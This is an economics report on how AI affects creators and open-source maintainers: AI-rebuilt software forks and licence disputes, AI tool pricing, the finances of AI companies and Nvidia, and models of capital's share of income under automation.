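The appeal did not cover the two contract claims. One alleges that the companies broke the terms of open-source licences, and the other that GitHub broke its own agreement with users by selling licensed material. If the programmers win, they may still struggle to show how much money they lost. The book authors could point to a legal minimum of $750 a book, but the programmers offered their code for free and would have to show how much a missing credit cost them.

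### Rebuilding a project with an agent

Training uses a project to improve a general model, but a coding agent can also write a substitute for that project. It reads the code or documentation, writes its own version and runs the original project's tests, which check that a program gives the right results. When a test fails, the agent corrects its code and tries again. With enough tests, it hardly needs to read the original code.

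Copyright protects a program's code but generally not what the program does, so anyone who independently writes a substitute can release it under any licence they like. Bleasel (2026) describes several cases in *The value of open source* and calls a version rebuilt this way by an AI agent a "slop fork", a term from Malte Ubl of the web-hosting company Vercel.

The clearest licence dispute is over chardet, a small program that detects how a text file is encoded. In March 2026 its maintainer rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and replaced its copyleft licence with the MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that this was not a "clean-room" rewrite, in which programmers work from a description and never see the old code. Two open-source lawyers thought the change was probably legal, but no court has ruled on it. If they are right, a company can now build chardet into a closed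 product without sharing its changes. Pilgrim charged no licence fees, so he loses no income from them, but he can no longer count on improved versions of his work staying open.

AI can make it hard to prove that a clean-room rewrite was made independently of the original code. Even an agent that never opens that code may have learned from it during training, which is more likely for popular projects.

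A company may rebuild a project even when it is free to copy the code. Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites, and gives it away under the MIT licence, so its competitor Cloudflare could have used the code. Cloudflare instead made its own version, vinext, and now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js sites on its hosting service. Vercel reported seven security flaws in the early version within its first week, and the security company Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked users' sessions. Vinext has since reached version 1.0, and Cloudflare's agents track changes to Next.js every day.

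The makers of tldraw, a digital whiteboard that developers can add to their apps, worried about the same thing. In February they proposed moving their tests to a private repository so that nobody could use them to rebuild the product. Steve Ruiz, who runs the project, later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed where they were. But the worry was reasonable. In October agents directed by the developer Theo Browne translated the compiler for Microsoft's programming language TypeScript into another language, and the new version passed nearly all of the original's tests.

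Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, went further and closed its source code in April, leaving a smaller open version without the team features that businesses often want. The company cited security, since AI tools can search public code for weaknesses, and compared openness to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, rejected this argument a few days later and stayed open. Because Cal.com gave security as its reason, its decision is weak evidence that companies close their code for fear that others will use AI to rebuild it, even though an open alternative to an established product is especially easy to undercut.

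### What were these projects selling?

On one reading of these events, openness now helps whichever competitor has more capital. Vercel pays people to design and improve Next.js, and Cloudflare can use agents to follow their work and earn money from hosting the result. Licences used to offer some protection. Elastic and Redis, whose data software had been open source, adopted terms that restricted cloud providers from selling hosted versions, and both later returned to open source under the AGPL. Such terms don't help if a cloud provider can have agents write a substitute. Rebuilding can also be very cheap. A developer at the database company Neon rebuilt its web console in about half a day for around $100, though he was trying to show that the console was not the valuable part.

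Bleasel concludes the opposite, that these projects never made their money by selling code. Anyone could copy it, so the money had to come from hosting, a community, users' trust or the knowledge of the people who wrote it. He points out that Anthropic bought Bun, a set of JavaScript tools with no revenue, and that OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Either company could have copied the code for free, but they paid for the people who wrote it. Customers also still pay for hosting. AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source company that hosts databases, although the tools could set them up elsewhere.

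In both readings, the code earns little by itself and the money goes to whoever owns the complementary asset. They differ mainly in whose position they describe. Bleasel's account fits Vercel, which owns a hosting business, and the Bun team, whose expertise an AI company wanted. An independent maintainer with one useful package has no data centres and probably won't receive an offer from Anthropic. For that maintainer, "the code was never the product" means there was never much to sell, and a rebuilt version can take away the users and credit they still had.

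Agents also help small developers. Bleasel cites the programmer Simon Willison's argument that AI finally makes the freedom to change open-source code practical for ordinary users. Someone who could never have repaired a library can ask an agent to fix their own copy. Browne's experiment also shows that an individual can use agents to rebuild a large company's software. But the rebuilt version still needs someone to fix faults and keep up with changes in the original, and Cloudflare can pay for that work for much longer than an individual can.

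### Codeberg's two votes

Codeberg is a German non-profit association that hosts open-source projects and depends on donations. In July 2026 its members approved two motions, described in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026). The first commits Codeberg never to train generative AI on its users' code or data. The second changes its terms of use to ban "vibe-coded" projects. The second motion passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, and about half of the active members voted.

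The reasons were partly financial. AI companies' crawlers open every page on the site, including old versions of files that have not changed, although they could download each project in one step. Codeberg's donors pay for the extra load. The price of one type of storage drive has risen from €700 to €3,700, which Codeberg blames on demand from AI. Some AI-written projects with one developer and almost no users consumed at least as much computing power and storage as the site's largest community projects. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues also fear that people who generate single-use software will stop sharing small tools and learning from one another.

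Neither vote gets programmers paid when AI is trained on their code. The first binds only Codeberg, and outsiders can still download public code and train on it as far as licences and fair use allow. The ban can save donors money and keep the site for projects that people want to work on together. Developers it covers will have to host their code elsewhere, and the largest alternative is Microsoft's GitHub.

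## The price of AI tools and the profits of those who sell them

AI companies have paid little or nothing to most of the people whose work trained their models, but they pay a great deal for chips, electricity and researchers. They recover some of that cost from the designers, programmers and novelists who use the tools. If most of the $20 fee assumed in the logo example is profit, AI suppliers keep a good part of the gain. If the fee doesn't cover the supplier's costs, users are getting more than they pay for, and the price may rise.

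### What AI costs to use

Customers pay for AI by subscription or by use. OpenAI launched its first paid ChatGPT plan in 2023 at $20 a month, and programmers who rely on coding agents now commonly pay $100 or $200. Those who pay by use pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text about as long as a word. Token charges bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

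Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The research firm Sacra reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), puts the number of paying users at just over 100 million, about one in twelve, and attributes roughly half of OpenAI's $10 billion quarterly revenue to consumers. If all the paying users are consumers, they pay an average of about $17 a month.

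The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions was falling about 40-fold a year. On other tests, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. AI as capable as that of 2023 now costs almost nothing. But this year's best model usually costs much more, and a freelancer whose rivals use it can't easily compete using a cheaper model that only matches an old one.

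Agents also use far more computation than chatbots. Suppose a chatbot's answer takes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, or 2 cents. Two years later the price has fallen to $1 per million, but the user now gives an agent a task that involves reading files, writing code, running tests and trying again. If that takes 3 million tokens, the task costs $3, which is 150 times as much as the chatbot's answer despite the lower price per token.

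Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern on a large scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so additional use must have brought in about ten times as much as the cuts took away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes, however, that some organisations have cut back because of the cost of coding agents.

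### When a $200 subscription pays for itself

Two hypothetical programmers each do 160 hours of paid work a month. One earns $50 an hour in a rich country, and the other earns $5 an hour in a poor one. An AI subscription costs each of them $200 a month and lets them finish in 160 hours work that used to take 180.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income before AI | $8,000 | $800 |
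| Hours of extra paid work needed to cover the fee | 4 | 40 |
| With AI, prices hold, after the fee | $8,800 | $700 |
| With AI, prices fall by 10%, after the fee | $7,900 | $610 |
| Without AI, prices fall by 10% | $7,200 | $720 |

The same tool, with the same effect on output, leaves the first programmer $800 better off and the second $100 worse off. To break even, the first needs to produce 2.5% more and the second 25% more. If AI then pushes prices down by 10%, the first programmer should keep the subscription but is worse off than before AI existed. The second should cancel it, and still loses a tenth of their income. In the poor country, a $20 plan would pay for itself after four extra hours of work, if it included enough use.

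All of this depends on customers wanting the extra work. A programmer with too few orders works shorter days instead, and still pays the fee.

Rich Harris, who created the open-source web framework Svelte, objects to having to pay at all. Programming used to need nobody's permission, because anyone with a computer could download the tools for free. Now, Harris says, programmers "pay rent to a Silicon Valley company" to write software, an idea that would have seemed absurd until very recently. The old tools are still free, and a hobbyist can ignore AI, but someone who sells software has less choice, as the last two rows of the table show. A subscriber also has to accept any price increase or lose the tool, whereas a programmer who has bought a laptop can keep using it if the manufacturer raises its prices.

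AI companies waive the fee for some open-source maintainers. GitHub has given some of them Copilot for free, and in February 2026 Anthropic offered up to 10,000 people six free months of its $200 plan. Applicants generally had to be a main maintainer or core team member of a public project with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. They also had to have worked on the project in the previous three months. Anthropic invited maintainers who didn't meet these criteria to apply if much other software depended on their project.

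The offer was worth $1,200 to a maintainer who would have bought the plan anyway. If all 10,000 places had gone to such people, it would have been worth $12 million in total, which is what Anthropic took in every hour and a half in the third quarter. The thresholds favored visible projects, so someone who maintained an obscure but essential component had to make a special case. After six months, a maintainer who has come to rely on the agent faces the same price as everyone else.

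### How open-weight models limit prices

Hosting companies compete to offer the same open-weight models, so the price of using such a model falls towards the cost of chips and electricity. A company with a closed model can then charge extra only for what its model does better.

MIT Sloan describes a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that measured this competition. Open models had about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release, and they soon made up much of the difference. They also cost 87% less to run. At that discount, $200 worth of use would cost $26, which the programmer in the poor country could earn in about five extra hours of work instead of 40.

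Nagle and Yue found that most customers still paid the higher price of closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, closed models processed nearly 80% of tokens. Often an open model was cheaper and better on the measures the researchers could observe. If customers had switched in those cases, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, and customers worldwide would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025. The researchers suggest that customers may find switching difficult, trust familiar brands or not know about the alternatives, but they can't separate these reasons with their data.

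Customers may also have had a good reason to stay with closed models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public tests miss many of the most impressive improvements in the best closed models. Small differences matter a great deal when an agent must complete many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, the first completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time and the second only 54%. A freelancer who earns $50 an hour and saves $5 on tokens by using an open model loses money if correcting the result takes ten minutes longer. For cheap, simple tasks, the open model may still be the better choice.

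The study's usage figures are already out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models processed 69.1% of tokens. But their share of spending would be only about 23% if they still cost 87% less than closed models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, and its data excludes purchases made directly from Anthropic.

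Industry reports on open models often come from organisations with a stake in those models. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) summarises a Linux Foundation report that Meta commissioned while it was promoting its own open-weight models. Nagle advises the foundation as its chief economist. In the report, 89% of organisations that use AI have open-source AI somewhere in their systems, and two thirds of organisations consider it cheaper to deploy. Both figures may be accurate, but the 89% includes any company that uses one small open model and spends the rest of its budget with OpenAI.

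### Free weights still need chips

Open-weight models are free to download, but running them requires hardware that costs money. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to save memory, lets a model with 30 billion parameters fit into 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming graphics card can hold. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters and take up 500 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre chips. If a suitable graphics card costs $2,000, it costs as much as ten months of a $200-a-month subscription, leaving aside electricity. But the model that fits on it is much weaker than the one the subscription provides.

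Most people who want to use a large open model therefore rent it from a host. They avoid paying a closed-model company, but they still pay the host for the use of its chips, which it has usually bought from Nvidia. In Teece's terms, free weights turn the model into a generic asset and make computing power the scarce complement.

Nvidia therefore benefits when good models are free. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion, or about 18 days of its recent profit. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Nvidia has good reason to keep the first promise, since more open models mean more demand for chips. The second promise is harder to judge, because the site could accept every type of chip and still make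 Nvidia's the easiest to use.

Someone also has to pay to train open models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the model's owner. Owners must be counting on later benefits, such as developers who build on their models and stay with them. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi) suggests two other sources of support. One is what closed-model companies spend, if open-model developers train on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. The other is probable but hard-to-measure help from the Chinese state.

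None of these supporters has promised to keep funding open models. If they stopped, people could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would fall behind, and closed-model companies could raise prices more freely. Competition from open models benefits small producers who use a paid AI service, even if they never use an open model themselves, so they have an interest in that competition surviving.

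Interconnects gives a more optimistic forecast, in which a few closed-model companies dominate the most advanced AI, much as a few firms dominate cloud computing, while open models create more value in total but spread the revenue across many businesses. That would benefit hosting companies and firms that adapt models to particular industries, but illustrators and open-source maintainers would gain mostly as customers.

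### Three sets of accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all disclosed results for the third quarter of 2026, though OpenAI's became public through reports of what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares OpenAI with Anthropic, and Nvidia published its own figures for the quarter that ended on 25 October.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
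|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −$0.6 billion | +$77.5 billion |
| For each $100 of revenue | −$109 | −$3 | +$67 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

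OpenAI makes a loss even though its revenue exceeds the direct cost of providing its services. *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, published by The Decoder, reports a gross margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026, which means that direct costs took 61 cents of each dollar of revenue. The larger expense is developing the next model. RTTNews reports that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, against $7.5 billion on the cost of revenue, and that more than $10 billion of the research spending went to Microsoft for services. OpenAI would save a lot of money by ending this research, but customers would soon leave for a rival with a better model.

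A company's operating loss can also be larger than the amount of cash it uses. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter but used $3.7 billion of cash. Part of the difference was pay in shares, which used no cash but reduced the existing owners' percentage stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic's filing to go public, made on 26 October and amended a week later, shows a company much closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo attributes the change to two items in the filing, $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding share-based pay and the donations, it made a profit of about 15% of revenue. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting rule. Notes that investors could convert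 into Anthropic shares rose in value as the company did, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

Most of what Anthropic's customers pay goes to the owners of computing hardware. According to Sacra, computing and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. These figures include the cost of training new models as well as serving customers. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, including $121 billion for Google's cloud service. Spread over two decades, these commitments come to about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

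Independent creators are a small part of this business. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over twelve months. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of about $19 a month each. A company that spends $2 million a year can negotiate a discount, while a freelancer pays the advertised price. Some of the $600 million in reductions came from these negotiated contracts.

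Nvidia, by contrast, kept 67% of its revenue as operating profit, after spending about 25% on producing its chips and other products and 8% on operating expenses. Its profit after tax and other items was $65.3 billion, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

### Who pays for the losses

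AI users don't yet pay enough to account for Nvidia's earnings. Its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion was about four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together received from customers. Other companies sell AI too, and many chips will serve customers for years, but much of Nvidia's revenue must have come from investors, lenders and the other businesses of large technology firms. Anthropic alone raised a record $81.3 billion in its November flotation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

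Investors in AI companies are subsidising both the users of AI tools and Nvidia's shareholders. Users get better models than their payments would finance, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A freelancer who uses AI to finish a logo in four hours instead of ten owes part of that saving to investors who hope for later profits. Nvidia's shareholders receive much of the money that AI companies and their cloud suppliers spend on chips.

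The subsidy can end if investors stop believing in those profits, or if they start to demand them. OpenAI had costs of $20.9 billion and revenue of $10 billion, so with the same customers and costs it would have had to charge 2.09 times as much to break even. A $200 subscription would cost $418, and the programmer in the poor country would need 84 extra hours of work a month to pay for it. Anthropic would have had to raise its prices by only about 3%, which would bring a $200 subscription to $207.

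OpenAI is unlikely to double its prices while customers can switch to Anthropic or an open-weight model. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company cut prices aggressively in 2026 while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Without raising its listed prices, it could still reduce free use, spend less on research or allow less work for the same fee. If a $200 plan covers half as many agent tasks as before, the price per task has doubled for anyone who used the full allowance.

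Advertising is another way to make money from free users. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that ChatGPT began showing ads in February, and that by August they were bringing in about $1 billion a year. That is only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. If advertising grows, small businesses may have to pay to appear in ChatGPT's answers, just as musicians accept lower royalties from Spotify in return for recommendations.

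Forecasts of when the losses will end have proved unreliable. Company documents described by Fortune (2025) projected that OpenAI's loss would still equal about three quarters of its revenue in 2028, and that Anthropic would break even that year. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit two years ahead of that projection. OpenAI's loss also fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109% in the third.

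Anthropic has told investors that it expects its gross margin to rise from about 50% to 77% by 2028, a projection described in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). At a 50% margin, something that costs $50 to provide sells for $100. To reach 77%, Anthropic could cut the cost to $23 and keep the price, or keep the cost and charge $217. Customers would barely notice the first change, but they would miss out on the lower price that stronger competition would have brought as the cost fell.

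### How much of the gain suppliers keep

Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The estimate counts only profits above the normal return on investment. Nordhaus put the innovator's initial share at about 7% and assumed that competition reduced it by about 20% a year.

Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 a year. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while the savings continue at $100 a year. Discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,211, so the innovator keeps 2.2% of the savings.

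OpenAI has so far lost money, so its share by this measure is negative, and its investors have subsidized its users. Nvidia is far above the average of 2.2%. At its latest rate, it makes about $261 billion a year. For that to be 2.2% of the gain from AI, the gain would have to be nearly $12 trillion a year, more than a third of everything the American economy produces. The gain is surely much smaller at present, so Nvidia must be either keeping a much larger share of it or receiving money that investors have spent in expectation of later gains.

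This is consistent with Nordhaus's figure, which is an average over five decades and thousands of innovations, most of them much easier to copy than an advanced chip. If the historical pattern holds, rivals will reduce Nvidia's margin, computing will become cheaper, and AI companies will have to pass most of the saving on to customers. But Nvidia's gross margin was slightly higher in late 2026 than a year earlier, so rivals had not visibly begun to reduce it.

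Estimates of user surplus also suggest that users get most of the value of AI tools. Nguyen put American users' surplus in July 2026 at $183 billion a year. OpenAI's consumer business takes in about $20 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, and Anthropic's smaller customers paid about $9 billion over twelve months. Together, these amounts are less than a sixth of the American surplus, even though they include customers outside the United States.

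AI companies can't capture the rest of the surplus by raising the price for everyone. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, so few of that half would pay $20. The surplus belongs mainly to a minority who value AI very highly. To capture it, a company has to charge different people different amounts, as expensive plans and token charges do. A programmer who can no longer compete without an agent would pay more. The independent creators who gain most from AI may therefore face the largest price increases.

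Shareholders seem to expect something of the kind. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. At 20 times yearly profit, a fairly generous price for an established company, that value would require profits of $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year. It could reach such profits by selling much more AI at today's margins, which would still leave customers with a gain on every sale, or by taking a larger share of what each customer gains. If competition instead keeps its share of these gains near Nordhaus's average, shareholders will have paid for much of the customers' benefit.

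## If AI can do most work: the argument about capital's share of income

In today's trades, a person still directs the AI tool, talks to the client and checks the result. Economists also study a hypothetical case in which AI and robots can do all or nearly all work on their own. They ask how much of national income would still be paid for work and how much would go to the owners of capital. Capital here means everything productive other than labour, including machines, buildings and computing power.

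### Tasks that move to machines

*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, sets out an influential model of automation in which production is a long list of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Automation lowers labour's share of income by letting machines take over tasks that only people could do before. But cheaper production also makes customers richer, so they buy more of what workers still do, and people invent new tasks that machines can't yet do.

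Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, customers spend the same amount on each, and workers do 65 of them. Labour's share of income is 65%. If machines take over ten of those tasks, labour's share falls to 55%, and total wages fall by 15% unless output grows. Output has to rise by 18% to restore total wages, and a machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces won't raise output that much. If ten new tasks done by workers later replace ten done by machines, labour's share returns to 65%.

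Workers' pay also depends on which tasks the machines take, according to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026). The economist Alex Imas summarises two of the paper's examples in *What will be scarce?* Accounting software took over the simple part of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, but fewer people could do it. Inventory systems took over the harder part of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and wages fell. Illustration looks more like warehouse work, because image generators do much of what took years to learn.

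Under full automation, machines could take over each new task as soon as it appeared, so new tasks would no longer restore labour's share of income.

### Capital's share in a formula

Economists often describe how capital *K* and labour *L* together produce output *Y* with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, *σ*:

*Y* = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

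If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, capital's share of income is

*aK*^*ρ* / [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*].

With *K* and *L* both starting at 1, *a* is capital's starting share, here 35%. If the elasticity is 2, *ρ* is 0.5. Quadrupling capital per unit of labour then makes *K*^*ρ* equal to 2 and raises capital's share to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.65), or about 52%. The last two columns of the table are calculated with the same function.

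| Elasticity | Capital per unit of labour | Capital's share | Wage, compared with start | Total capital income, compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 52% | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 84% | 4.2 times | 42 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 35% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 35% | 5.0 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12% | 1.8 times | 0.46 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 0.5% | 2.3 times | 0.02 times |

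An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line because adding capital makes each unit of it less valuable. When capital per worker rises by 1 per cent, the return on capital falls relative to the wage by about 1/*σ* per cent. At an elasticity of 2, that fall is half a per cent, so owners gain more from the extra capital than they lose from the lower return. At an elasticity of 0.5, the fall is 2 per cent, and owners as a group end up with less than before.

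Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share falls to 16%. But the table changes only the amount of capital. Automation also changes the technology, which means a higher *a* in the formula. Capital's share can therefore rise for a while, and wages can fall, even if the elasticity stays below 1. As in Engels' pause, a low elasticity doesn't protect workers when new techniques make capital scarce.

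### Capital in the 22nd Century

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give the best-known version of the argument that capital will take almost everything. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes prevent it.

Their opening premise is that Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. On this view, when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. (Piketty was more cautious than this suggests. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he said an elasticity somewhat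 above 1 could explain recent decades but was "certainly not" necessarily the right explanation, and that robots might raise it in future.)

The next premise is that sufficiently advanced AI and robots will remove the need for human workers. Capital could then build and run more capital, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor would rise above 1, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Nothing like this has happened yet. In a June 2026 podcast with Imas and Patel, Trammell pointed out that even in American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value once the whole supply chain is counted.

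Patel cited a finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen although the number of transistors has grown enormously, which fits the pattern of a good that people tire of. But he also said that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. This may mean that AI is creating new uses for computing as fast as factories can make the chips, or just that the factories are temporarily behind.

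Trammell and Patel then note that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorest 50% own 1%. Property makes up about half the wealth of that poorest group, and most of it is modest houses that would contribute nothing to an automated economy. The rich also save more and can invest in private companies. Closely held firms now have 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Anthropic is one example of a company that ordinary investors couldn't buy shares in directly until it was worth more than $1 trillion.

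The authors conclude that, with no wages to offset these advantages, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. They see a global, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

### How high could the share go?

In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that capital's share can rise without approaching 100%. If the elasticity is above 1, the share rises as capital accumulates. For it to approach 100%, people must also keep accumulating capital forever, and they will do so only while the return covers depreciation and the compensation savers require for waiting.

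In the example with an elasticity of 2, suppose capital initially earns 15% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, the return falls towards 5.25% (0.35 × 15%) but never below it. If depreciation takes 5% a year and savers want another 4%, they stop adding capital when the return reaches 9%. By then there is 6.8 times as much capital per worker as at the start, and capital's share has settled at 58%. If depreciation and the return savers want totalled only 5%, savers would never stop adding capital and the share would approach 100%.

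AI may raise the return that equipment must earn to be worth buying, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, so it would have to earn about 33% a year. But the same progress also makes new machines more productive, which raises the return they do earn. Neither side has measured which effect would be larger.

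Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers while they still earn wages. In the same example, with a 50% tax on the return after depreciation, savers need 8% before tax instead of 4%. They stop investing much earlier, and wages end up 30% lower than without the tax. Workers would be about 16% worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

This objection depends on savers always demanding the same return. If the very rich kept investing at lower returns, for status or out of habit, workers would lose less. The objection also weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income, which is the situation Trammell and Patel have in mind. They accept that the tax would slow growth. In a later note, they mention a flat tax on consumption that would not discourage saving but would not prevent wealth from becoming concentrated either.

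### Wages after full automation

Capital's share of income could approach 100% without wages falling to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can do any work, though some jobs need a lot of it. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) In the model, AI eventually does all "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, if it isn't worth using computing power to do it.

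When all the work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and *A* is what one unit of it adds to output. A worker earns the value of the computing power they save. If *H* is 100 and *Q* is also 100, labour's share is 50%. When *Q* reaches 9,900, the share is 1%, but wages are the same as before. Albrecht writes that labour would become worthless if machines could replace it perfectly, but in Restrepo's model it keeps a positive value because computing power is never free.

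Restrepo also shows that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. The result also applies only to workers' total income. A copywriter whose work takes very little computing power to replicate could lose most of their income while a surgeon gained. Each person's best option is to move to the work they can do that would take the most computing power to replicate.

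Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that poor countries catch up by importing machines and know-how, which make their plentiful labour more productive. If machines can replace that labour, each country's income depends mainly on how much capital it already has. A programmer who earns $5 an hour from foreign clients likewise loses the advantage of low pay when an AI agent costs less.

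### Work that people want from people

Some customers care who does the work. *What will remain for people to do* adds that people may insist on human judgment in moral decisions, regardless of what machines can do. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where a human's involvement is part of the value, including teaching, nursing and hospitality as well as art. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas.

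In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. An illustrator who sells originals can benefit from this preference, but one who sells the same picture to hundreds of buyers largely can't. Using AI to produce more pictures could reduce the premium further.

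Trammell examines the idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough to keep labour's share high. Suppose people's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But with one unit of human work, labour's share of spending is 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten. By then people have so much of what machines make that another unit is worth almost nothing.

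Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall, because the formula leaves out new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy today, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Human company also takes time, and people give up more by spending time on it as the alternatives improve.

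Imas replies that singers are too narrow an example, since education, care and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will hold steady. But many of those workers do things that machines can't yet do, so we can't tell from their number how many customers would pay extra for a human if a machine were just as good. Imas says economists lack data on this.

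### The falling labour share

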